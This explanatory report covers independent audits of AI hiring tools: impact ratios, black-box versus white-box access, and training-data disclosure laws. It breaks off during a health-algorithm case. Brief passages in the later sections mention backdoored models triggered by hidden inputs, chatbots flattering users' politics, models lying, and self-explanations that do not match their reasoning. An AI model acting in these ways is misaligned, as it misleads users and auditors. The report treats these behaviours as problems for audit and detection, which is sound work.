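# Independent auditing of AI systems in companies

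## What is an independent AI audit?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. It is independent when the auditor did not build, sell or run the system and has no stake in the result. Companies use AI to screen job applicants, answer customers and carry out other tasks, and an audit is one of the few ways outsiders can learn whether such a system behaves lawfully and fairly. Most examples in this report come from hiring, because regulators have been active there and researchers have collected much evidence.

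### Who holds what in a hiring tool

Okta, which sells login software to businesses, posts the *Gem Independent Bias Audit* on its recruiting site. The report covers hiring software from another company, Gem, that searches for candidates and helps recruiters review applications. To do this, Gem passes data to OpenAI's models, which run on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Suppose a rejected applicant suspects that software like this is biased, and an auditor agrees to investigate. OpenAI has the data used to train its model. OpenAI and Microsoft have the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Gem has the instructions that go with each request and the code that Gem says first removes names, locations and demographic indicators from profiles. The employer controls some settings, such as how long the system keeps records, and makes the hiring decision.

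Other vendors divide the work in much the same way. With Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, the employer's administrators turn the feature on and write the criteria for each job, so two employers using the same product may screen applicants quite differently. Records of use can be short-lived. Pinpoint, which uses only OpenAI for its language models, keeps one set of logs for 14 days and another for as long as its general retention policy allows.

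The developer of an AI system builds the model, the vendor sells a product based on it, and the deployer uses that product in its business. One firm may be all three. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the hiring company pymetrics, which was both developer and vendor. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics trained a model for each client, using the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of whom to recommend. The client therefore supplied part of the training data.

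The company legally responsible for how an AI system is used is not always the one that controls the technology. Under Ashby's *Product Specific Terms*, customers who use its AI interviewer are responsible for keeping records and for any bias audit the law requires. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that employers are generally liable for discriminatory screening but often cannot see the training data or weights behind it. They also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole supply chain, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong as a general rule, since their case rests on a review of literature and law, and the vendor pymetrics was able to give Bommasani and colleagues records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. However, those records covered the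 vendor's recommendations and not the employers' final choices.

### What separates an audit from other checks

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) also requires a predetermined baseline, which may be a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy, and an auditor who is operationally independent of the party being audited.

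Some researchers use the word "audit" more narrowly. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of *Auditing AI* (2026), describes audits in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) as probing a system from outside, without direct access to its internals. The report on Okta's site would hardly count under that definition, since the auditor worked from documents, interviews and samples of the company's test data. The broader definition covers both kinds of work.

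An internal evaluation lacks the independence of an audit. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" when a product team tests its own system. An internal audit department with real power over the product team is harder to classify, but Mökander would accept it as an auditor if it operates independently.

An impact assessment is usually an organisation's own analysis of whom a system might harm and how it will respond. Under UK data protection law, for example, the assessment must set out the risks to people's privacy, the controls that reduce them and the trade-offs involved. In the audits covered by *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, checked whether hiring-tool providers had completed these assessments properly, and so used the companies' own assessments as audit evidence.

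A certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a named standard. An audit may lead to a certification, but many audits end in a list of findings or a published article.

### Who does the auditing

The audited company pays a commissioned auditor, but not an uninvited one such as a journalist, researcher or regulator. The terms for these two kinds of auditor vary between papers. Cen and Alur call the first kind "external" and reserve "third-party" for the second, whereas *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) uses "third party" for any outside auditor who is independent of the organisation. Readers can therefore infer little about who paid for an audit when a company's website calls it a "third-party audit".

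Whether an auditor is commissioned or uninvited affects what they can examine. A commissioned auditor can usually read documents and question staff, but the fee can create a conflict of interest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) contrasts such collaborative work with adversarial audits, in which outsiders review a system without access to its underlying data, parameters or documentation. But companies sometimes cooperate with uninvited auditors too. The providers audited by the ICO agreed to take part and let the regulator see their design documents. Under its agreement with the Stanford-led team, pymetrics provided data but could not edit, restrict or veto the research.

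### What an auditor examines, and when

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines who in the organisation is accountable for the system's risks and whether they do their job. A model audit examines the model separately from any one product. An application audit examines the product in use, with a particular employer's settings and applicants.

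In the Gem example, a model audit would cover OpenAI's model, an application audit would cover Gem's tool as an employer has set it up, and a governance audit could cover any of the firms. A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off that each look unbiased alone but discriminate when combined. This could happen if the parser misreads a few foreign degrees, an error that does little damage until the ranking algorithm gives degrees heavy weight and the employer interviews only the top few candidates.

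Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, prefer a different division, into data, model and deployment. In their example, an insurer uses an AI system to set premiums. The auditor submits test applications and finds that customers in certain parts of town get higher quotes. With access to the company's systems, the auditor then traces the gap to old data, from a time when those districts had more young drivers and more reported accidents. Their scheme treats training data as a separate category, which helps in finding causes, but the three-layer scheme is better suited to questions such as whether anyone at the insurer was responsible for checking the data's age.

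Audits also differ in timing. Auditors can test a system on hypothetical cases before its release or examine its past behaviour afterwards. Audits after release may follow an incident, recur at fixed intervals or run continuously. New York City's hiring law requires a bias audit no more than a year before a tool is used. Vendors update models and employers move cut-offs between yearly audits, so Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing at least quarterly and after major changes. They do not say what that would cost a small employer. The *Blueprint* calls for continuous audits at the application layer, where changes to models and cut-offs affect people.

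### From "fairness" to a number

No auditor can test whether a tool is "fair" until someone has turned the word into a measure, a threshold and a population. In hiring, the usual measure starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects. The impact ratio compares groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

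If a tool recommends 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. The threshold commonly comes from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool would fail that test. Bommasani and colleagues also require the difference to be statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance alone.

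The population is the step that readers are most likely to overlook. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the trouble with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Invented figures make it plain:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
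|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled figure is perfect, and the finance employer has a serious problem. (So does the warehouse, where the ratio for white applicants is 0.63.)

The pymetrics data showed a similar pattern. Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every racial group met the 0.8 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately because, under US guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data to test, and those positions received about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. About 62 per cent of applicants did not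 report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study, which makes the exact shares uncertain, but missing data cannot explain why the same known applicants give different results when pooled and when separated by position.

Each of these steps contains a value judgement:

- **The measure.** Comparing selection rates gives weight to equal chances of getting through. An auditor could instead compare how often the tool wrongly rejects qualified people in each group. As Sharma and Molamohammadi note, the common fairness measures conflict, so a system cannot in general satisfy them all.
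- **The threshold.** Nothing in statistics singles out 0.8. It is a decision about how large a gap to tolerate.
- **The population.** Pooling positions lets a group's gains in one job offset its losses in another. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and also which groups to compare in the first place.

*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, says that what counts as problematic discrimination is "a normative question" for the law and norms of each field. An auditor can compute a ratio but can't tell from the computation whether it is the right one.

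### Checking claims and checking criteria

NTIA also distinguishes two purposes of an audit. An auditor may check whether a system performs as the company claims, within the limits the company states. This check tends to allow a yes-or-no finding, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. However, a company that promises little can pass this check with a poor product. Alternatively, the auditor may apply criteria that do not depend on the company's claims, such as whether the outputs discriminate unlawfully.

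The 2025 audit of the pymetrics games, now a product of the hiring-software company Harver, combines the two. Harver ran the bias tests itself. BABL AI, the auditing firm it commissioned, checked Harver's statements against criteria that BABL had written for the New York law. The auditors read documents, interviewed staff, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. An impact ratio below 0.8 would not by itself mean failure, but one criterion requires the company to justify such a result by explaining its possible sources.

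No reported ratio was below 0.91. However, the published tables pool the positions and leave out the roughly two-thirds of applicants whose race was unknown. The audit passed the product but stated that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". The accompanying leaflet, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, claimed more than the auditor did, telling readers that the audit ensured the tools were "fair and unbiased".

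### Where AI audits come from

Commissioned audits come from accounting. Mökander dates the modern form to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. Uninvited audits come from field experiments on discrimination, which social scientists began in the 1950s and took up more widely in the civil rights era. Researchers sent out applicants who differed only in, say, race, so a consistent difference in treatment pointed to race as the cause. In a well-known 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback.

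People were examining software in a similar way by the early 1980s. Metaxa describes how rival airlines noticed their flights missing from the results of SABRE, American Airlines' booking system for travel agents, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned the practice. American's president had not denied the bias and, in Metaxa's paraphrase, had replied that the system was built to favour the airline.

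The field took its present shape in the 2010s. Researchers tested online advertising for discrimination, and in 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*, to which Mökander traces much of the later academic work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were markedly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Later research examined how this finding affected the companies.

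Researchers have since used the matched-applicant method in hiring again, this time to test language models. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports an experiment on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than comparable white men, often by only a few percentage points. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the instructions or removed the interview transcripts, leaving only the résumés.

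## Why test a system's outputs rather than inspect its training data?

The Wharton researchers judged language models by the ratings they gave to applications, not by the models' training data. This is output testing, which judges a system by what it returns or does for a given input. The auditor can choose the inputs or use records of real use. The main alternative is source transparency, or disclosing what went into a system, above all its training data and where that data came from.

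Cen and Alur argue that an auditor who has only a system's training data usually cannot tell how the finished system behaves. They accept that the data can reveal some problems. For example, if a hiring model learned from a company's past decisions, and the company used to turn down women, an auditor who reads those records will notice. They compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" and the trained model.

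### What an auditor learns from each kind of access

Inspecting the training data cannot settle whether a system discriminates, because a developer could build many different models from the same records. If the system scores job applicants, an auditor could learn from the data whether the records include enough women, whether the developer cleaned them, and whose past judgements the model learned to copy. These findings can justify suspicion, since a model may work badly for groups that its data barely cover.

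The training procedure covers the type of model, the goal that training optimises and the checks along the way. Reading it can expose a bad design choice. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it. That is plausible, but an auditor would have had to look at the posts, as the data scientists did, to learn which ones the weighting favoured.

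The skeleton is the model's structure without its weights. For the hiring tool, it might show that the system sorts applicants into job categories, gives each a score between 0 and 1 and then applies a cut-off. An auditor could use it to catch a false claim, such as a vendor's promise to ignore postcodes when the model has an input for them. When the social network X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed. But a skeleton does not show how the system will score anyone, because two models with the same structure can behave very differently.

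Applicants will face only the trained model. Auditors can have different levels of access to it. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. With a little more access, the auditor can also see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, such as its weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also examining every component.

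### One dataset, two models

It is hard to predict a system's behaviour from its training data because the same data can yield models that behave differently, a problem known as model multiplicity. A developer chooses a type of model and its settings, training starts from some set of initial weights, and the developer picks one of the trained models. Any of these steps can change which people the system selects.

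Models trained on the same data can make different errors, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer trains two models on a dataset of 100 men and 100 women, with 50 of each qualified for the job. Neither model selects an unqualified person, but model A wrongly rejects 15 qualified women, while model B wrongly rejects 8 qualified men and 7 qualified women.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
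| Men selected | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Women selected | 35 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.70 | 1.02 |

Suppose two hiring models trained on the same dataset are equally accurate, but model A fails the four-fifths rule and model B passes it. Model A might rely on unbroken employment, which counts against women who took time off to raise children, while model B might rely on the results of a skills test. The dataset includes both. A developer who chooses by accuracy has no reason to prefer either model, and an auditor who has only the dataset cannot tell which one the developer released. An auditor with black-box access can run 200 applicants through the tool and count how many men and women it selects.

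The two models are not even the extreme cases. Keep the 15 wrongful rejections and let *k* be the number that fall on women. The model then selects 50 − *k* women and 35 + *k* men, so:

women's selection rate ÷ men's selection rate = (50 − *k*) ÷ (35 + *k*)

This ratio runs from 0.70, when all 15 errors fall on women, to 1.43, when all 15 fall on men. The model satisfies the four-fifths rule for both sexes only if *k* is between 3 and 12. So even an auditor who knows the whole dataset, the model's accuracy and that every error is a wrongful rejection cannot tell which sex the model favours or by how much.

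The example shows that inference from data can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Real datasets may narrow the range of possible models considerably. In an earlier essay, *How Much Access Is Needed to Audit an AI System?*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues (2023) concede that an auditor may be able to work out which models are "likely" to emerge from a dataset. Training data are therefore evidence about a system's behaviour, but weak evidence when an auditor could test that behaviour directly.

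Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. The example above shows that it is not sufficient, since model A disadvantages women even though its data have equal numbers of equally qualified men and women. It is not necessary because a developer can correct for skewed data during training. If a dataset has 180 men and 20 women, the developer can count each woman's record nine times to give the two groups equal influence. This may not work well, since 20 records are few to learn from and repeating them adds no new information. But an auditor who concluded from the imbalance that the model was biased could easily be wrong.

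### Why black-box access is the minimum

Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model, because an audit has to reach a finding about one particular system. The training data, the procedure and the skeleton are each compatible with many systems that behave differently, so none of them alone can support such a finding. Access to the trained model can, and black-box access is the weakest form of that access.

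Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum an auditor needs. It does not reveal a developer's intentions, for example, and much of US law takes intent into account. How much more an auditor needs depends on the criterion. New York City's hiring law concerns unequal outcomes, and the measures it requires are simple rates, so Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs anything beyond black-box access and a realistic set of applicants. Checking whether a model has really "unlearned" someone's data may require more.

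There are also practical reasons to test outputs, and for many companies these probably matter more than the theory.

One reason to test outputs is to protect trade secrets. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and companies also guard their data closely. With black-box access, an auditor can test the system without seeing either. The company still takes some risk, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate. The cap would have to be high enough for the auditor to test enough applicants from small groups.

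One test can also serve many systems. As long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form, an auditor can send the same applicants through tools from three vendors, or through one tool before and after the vendor replaces the underlying model. An auditor who inspects training data has to start again with each dataset. Output tests also suit software better than they suit people. To test a human hiring team this way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved and have them assess a set of applications, and they might behave better than usual because they knew about the test. Cen and Alur write that results from an AI system, by contrast, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the version and settings that the employer uses. They also list protection against manipulated audits as a problem for future work.

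The last reason is that employers who deploy hiring tools are generally the ones liable, so they need a check they can carry out or commission themselves. To see the training data in the Gem example, Okta would have to ask Gem, and Gem would have to ask OpenAI, which publishes only a general description of its data. But Okta could send test applications through the tool or keep records of its recommendations. Uninvited auditors are in a similar position. A journalist may be able to get an account with a product but will almost never get its training data.

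### What data disclosure laws require

Lawmakers have nevertheless made training data a main target of transparency rules. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post a summary of their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary as well. Shen and colleagues use these laws to describe what they call the specification, enforcement and outcome gaps in data transparency policy.

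The specification gap is the gap between a law's goal and the information needed to achieve it. One committee of the California legislature wanted AB 2013 to help consumers make informed purchases, and another hoped it would reduce bias. The California Labor Federation backed the bill because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers. After industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, legislators weakened it. They replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", let developers give ranges instead of exact figures, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. A model that only scores applicants, like those of pymetrics, therefore appears to fall outside the law, even though unions supported it partly because of hiring.

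The final text of the law covers 12 topics, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, when the data were collected, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law also applies to some companies that adapt other firms' models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises all companies that materially modify another firm's model to check whether the law applies to them.

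For the dataset of 200 applicants, such a summary might describe between 100 and 1,000 personnel records, bought from a recruitment agency, containing personal information and cleaned of duplicates. That description would be true of both model A and model B. Shen and colleagues argue that even to check whether the data were representative, an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. A person who wanted to know whether a model had trained on their records would need to be able to look them up, and no current policy requires developers to allow that.

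The EU summary is more structured. As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, providers fill in a six-page template that covers the model, its data sources and the processing of the data. Its main purpose is to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection. The summary's silence on whether a hiring tool is fair is therefore not a failure by its own standard. (The Act sets separate data rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring.)

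Even for copyright, disclosures like these may reveal too little. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) compares copyright rules and proposals for AI, including a call in a European Parliament report for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. None of them would require a developer to measure how much a given work influences a model's outputs, so even a complete list would leave that influence unknown.

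### Enforcement and compliance so far

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues base their warning on US food labels, a common model for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

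Nobody can reliably reconstruct a training dataset from a model's outputs. A model may have learned from a document without ever reproducing it, and it may combine fragments into a passage that matches, word for word, a text that was not in its data. Querying a model also will not show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled the data were paid. To verify what a company discloses about its training data, a regulator would often need the data and the staff to examine them.

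AB 2013 is weak in this respect. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the statute does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. To enforce it, the state would probably have to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if the missing disclosure cost them money. A developer may also decide that the penalty for disclosing too little is a smaller risk than the copyright and privacy suits a frank disclosure could invite. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has since asked for money to monitor and enforce the requirement, so enforcement may become stricter.

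Most large developers have complied with AB 2013, at least formally. OpenAI posted a short document that groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. In one brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube, Google acknowledges that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, but judged none specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright.

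xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, posted a disclosure in similarly broad terms and sued to block the California law, AB 2013. It argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company appealed, and at a hearing on 18 November a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

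The EU law has larger penalties but started more slowly. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2025, while older models have until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. They faced little risk of a penalty at that point, because the EU could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

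Three weeks later, on 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. But the AI Office has limited capacity. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The count of five summaries in January may therefore reflect the lack of penalties at the time more than the law's long-run prospects.

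### Whether disclosure changes anything

A developer's accurate and detailed summary will matter only if people understand it, have other products to choose from and put enough pressure on the developer to change its practices. If any of these conditions is not met, the result is what Shen and colleagues call the outcome gap.

California told the appeals court that AB 2013 will help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). But many developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get, so their training data may differ little. An employer comparing two hiring tools built on the same OpenAI model would find the same summary of that model's training data for both. Shen and colleagues think disclosures should instead serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret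 them for others.

Companies may also respond to disclosure rules in unhelpful ways. When US rules required food producers to disclose sesame, more products began to list it, because producers were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material is similarly safe for the company, because it covers almost any case and commits Google to very little.

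The evidence for this gap is thinner than for the other two. Shen and colleagues published their paper less than a month after AB 2013 took effect, and their argument rests largely on food labels, home loans and privacy notices. AI disclosures could turn out better, particularly if researchers and regulators read them. But the disclosures produced under these laws so far would not help an auditor decide whether a particular hiring tool treats women fairly.

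### Who gains from looking only at outputs

Some researchers argue that testing outputs is not enough. In July 2026 a group of them joined the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit organisation, in asking a US appeals court to uphold AB 2013, California's AI transparency law. They argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, as reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One of their reasons is that a model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data and it memorised the answers. Auditors can largely avoid this problem by writing new test applications instead of relying on published tests.

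California claims only that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from, which is compatible with Cen and Alur's position. In Farley and Lansang's insurance example, the auditor found the price gap by testing outputs, then needed the company's old data to explain it.

Limiting auditors to outputs would suit developers and vendors that want to keep their data private. In its lawsuit over California's training data law, xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That limit would give xAI much of what it is seeking in court. It would also help any developer that fears copyright or privacy claims. CAIDP points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that some of the material xAI wants to protect as proprietary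 came from other people.

Employers would also gain, since they could meet such a rule without information that their vendors refuse to share. Job applicants would gain if the tests exposed discrimination, but they would lose something too, because a rejected applicant who wants to contest a decision may need to show that the developer cleaned its data badly. The clearest losers would be people whose writing or personal information a company used without permission to train a model, and the workers who labelled the data. Their complaints are about how the company made its system, and it could have wronged all of them even if its hiring tool had a perfect impact ratio.

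Cen and Alur have a possible conflict of interest because their funders include a joint project of MIT and IBM, which sells AI systems. Nothing suggests that this funding shaped their conclusion, and readers can check the central step of the argument themselves with the two-model example. A greater concern is that Sarah Cen co-wrote the 2023 essay, the 2024 paper with Alur and the study by Shen and colleagues, so agreement among these works should not count as three independent findings.

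None of these works proposes limiting auditors to a system's outputs. Cen and Alur want auditors to have at least black-box access, and more when the question requires it. They also support data disclosure because it can encourage developers to take more care. The 2023 essay suggests that requirements could vary with company size.

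## What can output testing not show?

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with only this access will miss rare failures, may draw false conclusions and often cannot tell why a system behaves as it does. Many of their examples concern highly capable general-purpose models, where one dangerous answer can matter more than the average answer, so not all of their points apply equally to an employer's résumé screener.

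### Why a clean result can mislead

An auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs a system might receive. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because it misreads an unusual page layout. If the auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen applications, the chance of never seeing this error is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The same 1,000 applications would give a good estimate of how often the tool selects men and women. Output testing is therefore much better at measuring common behaviour than at ruling out rare behaviour. It is worst at detecting failures that someone has hidden, such as a "backdoor", which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

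A reassuring result about common behaviour can also be wrong. *KAISEN* (2026), which is about auditing models that predict patients' risks, gives three possible explanations when a test finds no disparity: there is none, the test looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The printed result looks the same in each case.

Tests of hiring decisions can miss bias that appears only when the prompts are more realistic. Earlier studies had found that a short instruction against bias could remove most racial and gender differences from language models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only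 the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models then favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates. They could also infer race from membership of a college alumni group, a clue that may remain after a tool removes names. The models' explanations of their decisions sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

This supports the warning by Casper and colleagues that results depend heavily on the inputs an auditor chooses. However, Karvonen and Marks also tested outputs, and found the bias by using better inputs. To repeat their test on a real hiring tool, an auditor would not need the model's weights but would need the employer's actual instructions, which are outside-the-box information. Karvonen and Marks used access to the open models' internals to repair the bias. They neutralised patterns of internal activity associated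 with race and gender, which brought the differences below 2.5 per cent in every case. An employer that rents a closed model through a vendor can't make this repair.

### Why causes stay hidden

An auditor with black-box access cannot examine a system's parts separately. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model scored the application badly or a separate filter removed it. Auditors can change one detail at a time and watch the score, but Casper and colleagues warn that such methods often fail to identify the real cause. They add that a language model's explanation of its own decision tends not to match how it reached that decision.

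In business use, the cause of a disparity may lie outside the model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, covering about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, using filters and keywords they choose, and then draw up shortlists by hand. Men and women did equally well overall, but in the middle salary range women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 of men's. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce but were absent from the records.

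The 0.786 figure deserves some caution because it is close to the four-fifths threshold and about a quarter of the records did not list gender. The absence of older candidates is harder to dismiss. But the audit could not establish the cause of either finding. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, and the agency kept no record of the keywords its staff chose or of the candidates each search left out. Unlimited queries to TalentClue would have shown how it responds to a given search, but not what the staff had searched for.

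### What white-box and outside-the-box access add

With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently. The model's gradients show how small changes to an input would change the output, so the auditor can move towards inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more, to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. This fine-tuning test is useful for a model that might help someone commit a crime, but rarely for one that screens résumés.

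Auditors can also examine what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If an auditor cannot tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. Auditors could likewise test whether a hiring model represents an applicant's sex or race, but finding that it does would not prove that the model uses this information in its decisions.

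Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. It helps an auditor decide what to test. If the vendor has already tested thoroughly for differences by sex, the auditor can spend more time on age or disability. If the developer trained the model on ratings from an unrepresentative group, the auditor can look for biases that the group might share.

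Casper and colleagues based their case on a review of earlier research. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, have since measured the value of access directly. Sarah Cen also co-wrote the main argument for black-box access as a minimum. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They tried this on three tasks:

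- To estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, the auditor gained little from seeing inside. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors.
- To detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, access mattered most. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, however many queries it made. With the raw scores and the internal layers, the average rose to about 0.7.
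- To detect lies by language models, access to one internal layer was worth more than a large amount of data. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, against 0.90 for one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With both, it scored 0.98.

White-box methods have blind spots too. The average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, and for some kinds, more access made the results worse. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) uses internal evidence from a small language model, and its tests include a control that pairs this evidence with the wrong case. The paper does not claim that white-box access improves audits in general.

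The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input features and artificial data, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a commercial hiring tool. The result for group differences is still expected, because selection rates are calculated from a model's outputs. To measure those differences, an employer with a limited budget should probably pay for more test applications before paying for access to the model's weights.

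### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A system can pass a sensible test of its outputs because the test and the system share a mistaken goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

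The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race as an input.
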